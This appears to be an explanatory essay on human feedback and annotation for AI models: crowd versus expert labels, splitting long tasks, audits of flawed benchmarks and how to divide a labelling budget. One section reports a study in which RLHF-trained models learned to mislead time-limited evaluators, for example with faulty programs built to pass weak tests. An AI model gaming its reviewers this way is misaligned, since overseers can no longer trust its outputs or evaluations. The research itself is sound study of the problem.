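Whether an unusual label is a mistake or useful evidence depends on the project's aim. In the TikTok study, one crowdworker labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition hostile, while the other five labelled between 18% and 33% hostile. This person's labels were much like everyone else's on comments that simply promoted the far-right AfD party, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. If the developer is enforcing a written definition of hostility, this annotator may need more training. If the aim is to learn what people find hostile,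 the labels should stay, but six people who weren't screened for their political views are far too few to represent the public.

Many items raise both kinds of question. For a medical answer, the developer should ask clinicians whether the dose is right and patients whether they find the tone reassuring. A single vote on which answer is better combines the two judgements, so an answer with a dangerous dose may win because it sounds friendly.

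### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Screened crowdworkers seem able to replace an expert on short items with a clear rule. These studies can't show whether they could also do so on factual questions that are hard for non-specialists, because the studies score crowds against expert opinion, and a crowd can't outscore an expert whose answers are the key.

A better experiment would give the same hard items to large crowds and to several experts, then score both against independently established answers. For example, a laboratory can run a proposed chemical reaction, a biopsy can confirm a diagnosis, and a program can reproduce a suspected software bug. The researchers should choose the items before seeing how the crowd does, and participants should work separately and without a chatbot.

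With 100 crowdworkers per item, the researchers could estimate the share who are right to within about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish an item that 40% judge correctly from one that 60% do. If the share is above half for nearly all the hard items, crowds can replace experts, and the remaining question is how many votes to buy. If it is below half for many of them, the crowd is converging on shared mistakes, and experts would be worth their higher price wherever they do better on those items.

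Two hundred items would be enough to show a large difference between crowds and experts. The crowd's 20,000 judgements would cost about $1,700 at the 8.3 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid, so the experiment is affordable for short items. The crowd would need 15,000 hours if each judgement took 45 minutes, like the comparisons in Hwang and colleagues' study.

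## Can a long task be split into short ones?

Crowds become expensive when each judgement takes 45 minutes. Decomposition means splitting a long task into shorter ones that people can judge separately. If a developer could split a long comparison into pieces that take a minute or two, crowdworkers could judge them and the developer could afford several votes on each.

Supporters of splitting see most long answers as collections of claims, steps or passages, so they think checking every part is enough. Opponents reply that quality often depends on how the parts fit together. For example, one clause of a contract may require payment within 30 days and another within 60. A crowdworker who sees only one of these clauses will approve it, because each is clear by itself. If such faults are common, somebody has to read the whole contract.

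### Ways of dividing the work

Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, divided editing by type of work. Their word processor sent pieces of a document to Mechanical Turk workers, who shortened or proofread them in three stages, a pattern called Find-Fix-Verify:

1. Find. Several workers mark passages that need changing, and the program keeps the passages that enough of them marked.
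2. Fix. Other workers each rewrite a marked passage.
3. Verify. Another group votes on the rewrites and throws out the bad ones.

Someone asked to correct a whole paragraph may fix one obvious typo and stop, or rewrite sentences that were fine. In Find-Fix-Verify, each person has a job of a fixed size, and other people check every rewrite before it enters the document. The method suits faults that lie within a sentence or two, but nobody in the chain has to decide whether the document's argument makes sense.

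Splitting a long task into short ones can make the work more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily save time. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared arithmetic, sorting and transcription done as one large task or as a series of small ones. The small tasks took longer in total, but people did them more accurately and seemed to cope better with interruptions. Someone who loses their place halfway down a column of figures may have to start again, unless they have been working in small steps and recording each sum. These tasks are well suited to splitting because the parts can be recombined by a fixed rule, such as adding partial sums or joining pieces of a transcript end to end.

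The best-known early experiments in AI used models far weaker than today's, but they show other ways to split a task. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) divided behaviour by time. People watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip. The reward model scored every moment, and each clip's total replaced the single score in the Bradley–Terry formula. With less than an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

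Adding up the scores of short clips works well if the quality of each clip doesn't depend on what happens before or after it. But giving up a chess piece to win ten moves later looks foolish in a short clip. Very short clips also saved no time, because people took as long to work out what they were watching as they did with longer clips.

In OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues had a model summarise short passages of a book, then groups of those summaries, until a single summary remained. Annotators could judge each summary by reading only the text it summarised. People who had read the books rated only about 5% of the final summaries as highly as an average human-written one, and many of the summaries read like lists of events.

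The models of 2021 were partly to blame, but splitting the task can also hide which details matter later. If a character locks a drawer in chapter 2 and its contents explain a murder in chapter 30, someone who judges the summary of chapter 2 has no reason to object when it omits the drawer, and the people who judge later steps never see the drawer.

Mathematical solutions are better suited to splitting. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels on individual steps in about 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first incorrect one, since later steps may rest on the mistake. A reward model trained on the step labels was then used to select from many solutions to each test problem, and it picked one with the right answer 78% of the time. A reward model trained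 only on whether final answers were right did so 72% of the time, though it was trained on a different set of solutions.

A mathematical solution is valid if every step follows from what came before, so judgements of the steps can be combined into a judgement of the whole. However, an annotator who judges step 12 still has to understand the first 11, so it makes much more sense to give one person the whole solution and collect a label for each step than to send each step to a different person.

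### Splitting answers into claims

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether splitting helps crowdworkers with ordinary preference comparisons. A language model broke each chatbot answer into claims containing one piece of information each. The screen showed the two lists of claims next to the original answers, with less relevant claims in paler text and lines joining claims on the same subject.

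The researchers recruited 160 people and gave each of them ten comparisons, five with the claims and five with the plain answers. Their choices matched the existing label 66.3% of the time with the claims and 61.6% without. The gap was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, when the analysis left out the people who felt most certain. The claims also added an average of 18 seconds per comparison.

The claims seem worth the extra 18 seconds. Three independent votes without the claims, each with a 61.6% chance of being correct, would produce a correct majority 67.1% of the time, only slightly more often than one vote with the claims. The two extra votes would also probably take longer than 18 seconds, since the researchers excluded people who averaged less than ten seconds.

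However, the test was small, because everyone judged pairs from the same set of ten. The labels came from Anthropic's 2022 conversations. The crowdworkers who took part in those often disagreed with the company's own researchers, so matching the labels more often may not mean judging much better. The test also left out questions that needed specialist knowledge, so the results don't show that claims would help a crowdworker judge a medical or legal answer.

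Shi and colleagues don't recommend the method for judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. One participant warned that people might analyse the claims without reading the full answers. An annotator could approve ten true claims without noticing that they don't support the conclusion. The system reduces this danger by keeping the original text on the screen, so it is a reading aid for someone who still judges the whole answer.

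A simulation by the same researchers showed another limit. They had a language model score the claims and added up the scores for each answer. This worked better than scoring whole answers when the simulated annotators chose quite randomly, but the advantage of splitting levelled off as their choices became more consistent. Shi and colleagues attribute this to treating every claim comparison as equally important. A simple sum can let nine correct facts about a drug's history outweigh one wrong dose, even though a person can see that the dose matters more.

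### Forwards, backwards or no progress

Splitting can save a lot of time when it replaces a precise judgement with a simple one. In *ARM*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure a robot's progress as it took a towel from a pile, folded it and put it in a box. Annotators usually have to find the exact moments in a video when each stage begins and ends. Mao and colleagues instead had them mark whether the robot was moving towards the goal, moving away from it or making no progress.

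Five annotators tried both methods. In an eight-hour shift, each could label 250 samples with the three simple labels or 100 by marking the boundaries between stages. That is just under two minutes per sample with the simple labels and nearly five with the boundaries.

A running total turns the labels back into a measure of progress. As a simplified example, suppose six stretches of a video are labelled forwards, forwards, backwards, no progress, forwards and forwards. Counting these as +1, +1, −1, 0, +1 and +1 gives totals of 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. If the towel is in the box at the end, the task is complete, so dividing each total by 3 gives progress of 33%, 67%, 33%, 33%, 67% and 100%. The totals show the setback in the third stretch, which stage boundaries alone would not show.

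The last step depends on knowing that the robot finished the whole task. A robot could make a long series of forward movements by folding the towel neatly, then drop it beside the box. Mao and colleagues therefore trained their reward model to recognise completion separately.

Robots trained with the new reward model succeeded 92.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% for those trained with an older one that used stage boundaries. A further change to the training method raised the success rate to 99.4%. The two reward models differed in design as well as in their labels, so the labels may account for only part of the improvement. Towel folding is also only one task, and progress on it is usually easy to see, whereas it is much harder to judge whether the third hour of a software project was progress.

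### Lawyers comparing whole documents

The best evidence for judging a whole document at once comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers judge model-written documents for 30 legal tasks, such as explaining a merger agreement to a client or planning questions for jurors. The lawyers either compared two whole documents or scored one document at a time against an expert-written rubric. A rubric splits the judgement rather than the document, because the reader decides on each criterion separately and the points are added up. Each lawyer used only one method on a given task, but the group covered every task with both.

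There was no answer key, so the researchers built differences in quality into the documents. They instructed a language model to write an excellent, a good and an intermediate version for each task, varying six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and completeness. They measured how often the lawyers' judgements matched the intended order.

| Measure | Comparing whole documents | Scoring against a rubric |
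|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Pairs in the intended order, from individual judgements | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Mean rank correlation, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |

The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the three versions come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbours are swapped and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders would average zero, so the rubrics did little better than chance.

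The difference between 0.908 and 0.150 looks much larger than the difference between individual judgements because the researchers pooled about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels. If each comparison is right 66.9% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority will be right 93% of the time. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair can expect 66.9% accuracy.

Pooling more rubric scores wouldn't necessarily help. If a rubric gives no credit for what makes one version better, every lawyer who applies it will miss the difference. The two versions received the same number of points in about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues examined five rubrics in detail and found that most criteria related to the six qualities, but mainly to completeness. Two memos can both earn a point for mentioning a restriction on the client, even if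 only one explains what the client must do about it.

### How much of the result was length?

Choosing the longer document every time would have matched the intended order of quality in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers could have done well by favoring length. They spent little time on each comparison, which makes this more plausible.

To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent document in each of 300 pairs but regenerated the weaker one to make it longer than the excellent one. They then brought back 12 lawyers to judge the pairs again. The share of choices that favoured the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

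To estimate the effect of length, suppose it adds L percentage points when the excellent document is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, and that other differences contribute Q in both cases. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. On this estimate, about two-thirds of the original advantage went with length, and lawyers would choose the excellent document 57% of the time if the lengths were equal. That is only slightly above the 54.2% for rubrics, although the figures cover different pairs and length may have affected the rubric scores too.

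The study therefore no longer looks like strong evidence that lawyers recognise a quality in whole documents that rubrics miss. The lawyers weren't necessarily biased, though, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the regenerated documents may have improved as they got longer.

The instructions also raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real documents are more mixed, with deeper analysis in one and more exact wording in another, so a lawyer might find them harder to compare as wholes. Among lawyers with at least 20 years of experience, comparisons matched the intended order only 55.7% of the time, and rubric scores matched it 50.6% of the time. Perhaps these lawyers disagreed with the researchers about what makes a document excellent.

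The study also changed two things at once. Unlike rubric scoring, comparing two whole documents has the reader judge each as a whole and gives her something to compare it with. People often find it easier to choose between two things than to score one. Studies that changed only the splitting had a different result. Shi and colleagues kept the comparison and split the answers, which improved accuracy slightly. At Thomson Reuters, an AI judge's scores on separate criteria matched legal experts much better than its single overall scores did.

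A fairer test of splitting would have lawyers compare two documents of similar length, once as wholes and once criterion by criterion. Until someone runs that test, the legal study is stronger evidence for using comparisons than against splitting tasks. It is also a good reason to check whether a rubric can distinguish good documents from mediocre ones before paying lawyers to apply it.

### A conversation that can be split only once

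Some work is hard to split because each part depends on the last. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) describes about a year of work at IBM creating conversations to test chatbots that answer from a collection of documents. For every turn, an annotator wrote a question, checked the passages the system had found, searched for better ones and corrected the answer. In-house annotators took 60 to 75 minutes to create each conversation.

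In a conversation, each question depends on the previous answer. If someone asks about a financial planning course and then "How much does it cost?", changing the first question can leave "it" with nothing to refer to. The annotators therefore couldn't change earlier questions or passages once the conversation had moved on.

Giving every turn to a different person would also add reading, because each person has to read all the earlier turns. In a conversation of eight turns, that makes 28 readings in total. If creating a turn takes eight minutes and reading one takes two, eight people need a combined 120 minutes for work that one person could finish in about 64.

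Nothing comes before the opening question, so it can be split off from the rest of the conversation. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest giving it to a larger, less closely supervised group as a separate task with a specific aim. For example, annotators could write questions that force the chatbot to ask for clarification, such as "What time does the park close?" when there are several parks. Experts would then write the remaining turns, with only one sentence to read first. The larger group could also supply more varied questions.

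The researchers based this advice on their experience and didn't test it against conversations written entirely by one person. Writing opening questions also takes some skill, because the writer has to know the documents well enough to guess where a conversation might lead.

Some faults in a conversation appear only when someone reads the turns together. A question that the documents can't answer is a useful test of a chatbot, but a conversation is a poor test if three of its four questions are unanswerable. Someone who judged each question separately could approve all four.

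A program can sometimes check a relationship between parts. At IBM, a conversation with Q questions had to use at least 2(Q − 1) different relevant passages, so one with five questions needed at least eight. But a person had to read the whole conversation to decide whether it moved naturally from one subject to another.

IBM also divided the work so that each person saw the whole conversation. Annotators from an outside supplier created conversations, and in-house annotators reviewed them, which took 30 to 45 minutes each. The reviewers accepted 69% of the conversations from outside and 87% of those their own group had written. They could correct an answer, but couldn't change the questions or add passages without disrupting the conversation, so they had to reject badly planned conversations.

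### Putting the parts back together

Even when the parts are independent, the developer needs a rule for combining the verdicts. Averaging hides a single serious fault, since an answer with 19 correct claims and one fatal dose scores 95%. The obvious alternative is to reject the whole if anyone rejects a part, but this also magnifies annotators' mistakes. Suppose a correct solution has 20 steps and an annotator wrongly rejects each step 5% of the time. If those errors are independent, the chance that at least one step is rejected is

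1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Three independent votes on every step would reduce this to about 14%, but require 60 judgements per solution.

Errors also build up when a task is split into filters. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which crowdworkers pick out useful app reviews, then useful sentences within them, and then sort those sentences into subjects such as security or performance. This spares them from sorting useless sentences. But if each filter keeps 90% of the useful material it receives, only 81% reaches the sorting stage, and the workers there can't recover the rest, however good they are.

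Contradictions between parts are even harder to catch. A contract with 20 clauses contains 190 pairs of clauses, and checking each pair separately would take far longer than reading the whole contract. It would also miss contradictions that only appear when three clauses are read together. An index of defined terms, dates and sums could narrow the search, but someone who can see the whole contract would have to decide what to include in it.

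Splitting a task can save money even when it increases the total working time, because the parts may not need an expert. Suppose an expert who earns $120 an hour needs an hour to judge a report. The developer could split the report into six parts that each take a crowdworker ten minutes to judge, plus three minutes to read the background. At $15 an hour, those 78 minutes cost $19.50. If the expert then needs 15 minutes to combine the verdicts and look for faults between the parts, the total is $49.50 instead of $120. The saving disappears if the expert's share takes about 50 minutes. That could easily happen if checking how the parts fit together means reading almost the whole report.

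Before splitting thousands of reports, the developer can have an expert judge a few dozen whole reports without seeing the crowdworkers' verdicts. If the crowdworkers' combined verdicts differ from the expert's, her reasons will help show why. A crowdworker may have missed a fault within one part, in which case better instructions or another vote may help. If the parts were sound but didn't fit together, more votes on each part would not have found the problem.

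## Do checks and time limits hold on difficult work?

An expert who spends 15 minutes checking crowdworkers' verdicts on a report may miss a fault that she would have found in an hour. People disagree about how often this happens on difficult work.

Some argue that a modest check by qualified people is enough. They expect it to miss some errors, but not enough to change any conclusions. Others reply that some errors are visible only to someone who redoes much of the work, so a short check will catch the obvious errors but miss the plausible ones.

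Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems for comparing models. Several were reviewed once before release and audited later by other people, so the audits can show what the first reviewers missed.

### Software tasks with unfair tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each task comes from a bug that programmers had already fixed. The model receives a description of the bug, and a program then runs the project's own tests on the model's fix. Programmers wrote those tests for one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that work just as well.

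OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled carefully. Three developers then independently examined each task, and OpenAI dropped it if any of them reported a severe problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI doesn't report a time per task, but says developers had time to get to know unfamiliar code.

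Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, was confident that only 5% to 10% of the 500 tasks were flawed, mainly because of the screening by three people.

By early 2026, the best models solved 80.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and were improving slowly, so OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks.

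In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. For example, the tests for one task covered three faults, only one of which was in the description.

The 59.4% covers only 138 tasks that models often failed, and unfair tests are one reason models fail, so it doesn't estimate the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark. But the engineers found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of the 500 even if all the tasks they didn't examine are sound. That minimum is well above Epoch's range, and in September 2026 Epoch's own page rated the benchmark "Flawed".

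The first reviewers may still have done quite well. If 16.4% of the tasks that survived the screening were flawed, those tasks made up 0.317 × 0.164 = 5.2% of the original 1,699. If every task that OpenAI removed was also flawed, then 73.5% of the original tasks were flawed, and the screening caught 93% of them. OpenAI thought the screening was probably too strict, but even if only half of the removed tasks were flawed, it caught 87% of the flawed ones. Many flawed tasks remained because a large share of the original tasks were flawed.

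If the three developers' misses were independent, the same figures imply that each noticed roughly 49% to 59% of the flawed tasks. With one reviewer per task instead of three, far more flawed tasks would have passed review.

The remaining flaws also matter more as models improve. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the 500 tasks. If 16.4% of the tasks were flawed, those flaws could explain at most a quarter of its failures. For a model that solves 80.9%, they could explain up to 86% of the failures. Task checks that are adequate for evaluating weak models can therefore be inadequate for strong ones.

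The actual share is probably lower than 86%, because models can pass some unfair tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning mentioned a feature that the task description didn't require. Later release notes for the software described that feature, and GPT-5.2 had apparently learned about it in training.

Errors in a benchmark can change how models rank, because a model that has seen the original fixes can gain points on flawed tasks that a more capable model fails. This weakens one argument for modest checks, that errors lower every model's score equally.

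### The replacement benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit, which *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Five software engineers then reviewed each marked task, forming their own opinion from the task itself before seeing the filter's analysis.

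The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, or 34.1% of the public set. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken, or 27.4% of the public set. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so the true share of "broken" tasks could be higher. Models can still pass some broken tasks, though. For 9.4% of the public tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests were too lenient, which makes a task easier. Another 24.7% had other faults. If models failed all of those, no model could score above 75.3%, but the best score was 80.3%, so models passed some tasks that the engineers considered unfair. The models may have inferred what the original programmers wanted or reproduced the fix from their training data, or the engineers may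 have been too strict.

### Five minutes for an expert-level question

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, written by nearly 1,000 contributors, most of them professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. Reviewers with a graduate degree in their field had to cover about 13,000 submissions, and one to three of them commented on each question. In a second round, the organisers and reviewers chose the questions to include.

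Reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. They mainly checked whether the question followed the guidelines, for example by having a single clear answer. Reviewing every submission once takes about 1,080 hours at five minutes each, compared with 13,000 hours at an hour each. Phan and colleagues acknowledged this limit and invited the public to report errors after the release.

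In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the company used one of its agents and independent experts to check all 321 of these questions that had no images. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on how one read the question. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* gives a slightly lower error rate and links the errors to the few minutes reviewers spent on each question.

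The exam's makers then ran their own check and estimated that 18% of the answers were wrong, which is still nearly one in five. The gap between 18% and 29% shows that auditing these questions is hard too. FutureHouse's method may count some correct answers as wrong, because the exam accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a new result can contradict the published literature.

The submission rule was another cause, along with short reviews. Contributors could submit a question only if leading AI models failed to give the official answer. This was meant to keep out easy questions, but it also let through questions with wrong official answers, since a model that answered one correctly would count as having failed.

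Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to produce such questions, and about 13,000 succeeded. If the official answer was wrong in 3.3% of the attempts and all of those passed the filter, they would make up 18% of the questions that reached the reviewers. (This is only an illustration, because some attempts were probably new versions of the same question.) Anyone who collects items that models get wrong should therefore expect many errors in the answer key and plan a more thorough check than for ordinary items.

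FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of advanced mathematics problems, also went through peer review before its release. Phan and colleagues cite it as an example of an expert-written benchmark that went through several stages of review. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. Some corrections may have changed a problem's wording rather than its answer, but 42% is still surprisingly high for mathematics, where people often assume that checking is easy. A reviewer can quickly check a short, clear proof, but if the solution skips steps or relies on a long calculation, checking the final number may take almost as long as solving the problem.

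### Training a model to pass a short check

The errors in these benchmarks were accidents. Feedback used for training creates a further problem, because the model learns to produce whatever reviewers approve. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models that are now well out of date. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training against a reward model.)

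In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from three to five people who had worked without a time limit. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run it and write their own tests.

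The researchers trained the question-answering model separately with two reward models. One learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and the other from public votes on general chatbot answers. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot, evaluators had written roughly two simple tests per program.

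| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot votes | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved them more often. Reduced effort by the evaluators doesn't explain this. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the models were trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

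Three minutes was too short even before training, because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which takes most people about a quarter of an hour to read. Before training, evaluators were wrong about 41–43% of the outputs, compared with about 50% if they had guessed. Training raised the error rate, although the time limit stayed the same. With the reward model based on similar answers, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

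Giving people more time to produce the training feedback may not solve the problem alone. The evaluators whose judgements trained that reward model had no time limit. When the researchers instead rewarded models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding something other than correctness.

The programs show how a model can exploit a weak check. Before training, faulty programs usually failed the evaluator's first test. After training, some faulty programs passed all of the evaluator's three to five tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's faulty program. The trained model's code was also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their tests.

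This result gives some support for using checks, because running the full set of tests would have exposed that program in seconds. The evaluators had to write their own tests within ten minutes, which covered too little.

The experiment kept the time limits fixed, so it can't show whether the evaluators would have caught the errors if given half an hour. It also covered only small models and two kinds of task. Stronger models would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but the experiment gives no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be easier to spot.

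### Are the audits too harsh?

Supporters of modest checks reply that audits find so many faults because they start with suspicious items. This is a good reason not to apply the 59.4% to all of SWE-bench Verified, but at least 16.4% of the full set is faulty even if every other task was sound. The 34.1% for SWE-bench Pro is also a share of the whole public set, although engineers reviewed only the suspicious part. FutureHouse examined every chemistry and biology question without an image, and Epoch's 42% is a share of all FrontierMath problems.

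Audits can also overcount flaws, because more reviewers have more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose each engineer wrongly reports a flaw in 10% of sound tasks. With six engineers, 47% of sound tasks would receive at least one false report. If the team that rechecked the reports wrongly confirmed a fifth of those tasks as flawed, about 9% of all sound tasks would count as flawed. In the audit of 138 tasks, that would produce at most about 13 false findings, far fewer than the 82 that OpenAI reported. False alarms could matter more for SWE-bench Pro, since the engineers reviewed only tasks that were already under suspicion and may have expected to find flaws.

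Supporters also point out that the auditors had better tools than the original reviewers. OpenAI says that flaws are easier to detect now than even a short time ago, because models can inspect tests and attempted solutions in much more depth. This is a fair defence of the original reviewers, who didn't have these models, but developers who trained or tested a model with the wrong answers still had bad data.

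Better tools do improve the prospects for short checks. If an agent can run a program and show the reviewer a suspicious result, the reviewer may need only a few minutes to confirm the fault. But the SWE-bench Pro audit suggests a limit. The agents' review put overly lenient tests at 4.1% of the benchmark, while the engineers put them at 9.4%. These flaws are easy to overlook because an incomplete repair passes, and someone has to think of what the tests left out.

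The evidence so far suggests that one modest check is not enough for difficult items, but there is weaker evidence that too little review time was the problem. The five-minute limit on *Humanity's Last Exam* looks too short, but the developers who screened SWE-bench had time to learn the code and still missed many flaws. The datasets differ in subject, how many errors they had initially and how the auditors defined an error, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of review time.

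### How errors missed depend on review time

In a fair test, researchers would give different reviewers the same random sample of difficult items with different time limits, then compare their verdicts with answers that other people had worked out slowly. They should count both the sound items that reviewers rejected and the faulty ones they accepted, because a reviewer short of time could avoid accepting errors by rejecting everything.

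The two sides expect different results. Suppose a reviewer must read for s minutes before being able to notice a fault and then needs another k minutes on average to notice it. If the chance of noticing it stays constant from minute to minute after the reading, then

share of faults caught after t minutes = 1 − e^(−(t − s)/k), for t greater than s.

Some kinds of reviewer may also be unable to detect certain faults, however long the review. The table shows what each possibility would mean if k is ten minutes.

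| Review of each item | No reading needed | Eight minutes of reading needed | No reading needed, but 30% of faults invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, 5 minutes | 39% | 0% | 28% |
| Three reviewers, 5 minutes each | 78% | 0% | 54% |
| One reviewer, 20 minutes | 86% | 70% | 61% |
| One reviewer, 60 minutes | over 99% | 99% | 70% |

(The figures for three reviewers assume that they miss visible faults independently and that one objection is enough to reject an item.)

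If real results look like the first column, several short reviews work nearly as well as a longer one. If they look like the second, five-minute reviews are useless however many the developer buys, because reviewers spend the whole time reading. If they look like the third, extra time soon stops helping, and the developer needs a different kind of expert or a test that doesn't depend on someone noticing the fault.

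The experiment would need about 150 faulty items to distinguish a time limit at which reviewers miss 40% of faults from one at which they miss 25%. If one difficult item in five is faulty, that means a random sample of 750 difficult items. Reviewing every item under each of three limits (5, 20 and 60 minutes) would take up to about 1,060 hours, plus the time needed to establish the correct answers.

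The corrected benchmarks could reduce that cost. Researchers could give the original questions to reviewers who haven't seen the corrections, and use the corrections as the answer key. A second sample should contain a model's outputs from before and after training on human approval, since a time limit that works on accidental errors may fail on errors that survived training because reviewers accepted them.

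## How should a fixed budget be divided?

A developer can spend a fixed budget on more items, more votes per item, or more time and skill for each judgement. Giving reviewers an hour per review instead of 20 minutes, for example, means getting a third as many reviews for the same money.

People who favor labeling more items argue that a fourth vote on an old item mostly repeats the first three, while a new item can reveal a new problem. Those who want more votes per item reply that annotators disagree too often for one vote to reveal much about an item. Others would spend the money on experts, because cheap votes on difficult items can converge on a wrong answer.

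Suppose a developer has $600 to find out how often a new model's answers are better than the old model's. The developer can buy five crowd votes at $0.50 each on 240 pairs of answers, or one expert review at $25 on each of 24 pairs. (The example is invented, but $0.50 is within the range that Liu and colleagues paid per judgement, and $25 is about what Hwang and colleagues paid an expert to compare three reports.)

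### More items or more votes

If the developer wants an average, such as the share of votes the new model wins, two things make it vary from sample to sample. Items differ from one another, which gives the item variance, I. Annotators also differ over the same item, which gives the annotator variance, R. With N items and K independent annotators for each,

variance of the average = (I + R/K) / N.

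Adding votes to each item reduces only the part that comes from annotators, while adding items reduces both parts.

Now suppose preparing an item costs c₀ and each vote costs c. A budget B pays for N = B / (c₀ + cK) items, so the variance is

(I + R/K)(c₀ + cK) / B = (I·c₀ + R·c + I·c·K + R·c₀/K) / B.

Only the last two terms depend on K. One rises with K and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

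best K = √(R × c₀ / (I × c)).

If the annotator variance is four times the item variance, and preparing an item costs the same as a vote, the best K is √4 = 2. The table shows the results for other values of K when an item and a vote each cost $0.50.

| Votes per item | Items for $600 | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 11% above the minimum |
| 2 | 400 | minimum |
| 3 | 300 | 4% above |
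| 5 | 200 | 20% above |
| 10 | 109 | 71% above |

The preparation cost covers only what the developer pays for once per item, such as writing a prompt. Reading time belongs in the cost of a vote because every annotator has to read the item, so a long document is no reason to collect more votes on it. If the items already exist and are free, the developer should collect one vote each on as many items as possible.

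Agreement gives a rough idea of the variance ratio, because R/I is approximately (1 − α)/α, where α is Krippendorff's alpha. A ratio of 4 corresponds to an alpha of 0.2. The story readers' alpha of 0.07 gives a ratio of about 13, so the best number of votes at equal costs is between three and four.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a similar rule for dividing compute between more prompts and more sampled answers per prompt. If every answer takes the same compute and prompts add none, more prompts are better. Otherwise, the best number of answers per prompt rises with the 2/3 power of the ratio of compute per prompt to compute per answer. The power is 1/2 in the formula for votes, but the practical advice is much the same.

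### Errors that more votes can't remove

The variance formula assumes that annotators' mistakes average out. If all annotators share a bias b, the expected squared error is

b² + (I + R/K) / N.

Neither more items nor more votes reduces b², so once the second term is small, the only useful purchase is a less biased judgement.

In the $600 example, suppose crowdworkers are right 70% of the time on easy pairs and 45% on hard ones, and experts are right 90% of the time on both. A majority of five independent crowdworker votes is then right on 83.7% of easy pairs and 40.7% of hard ones.

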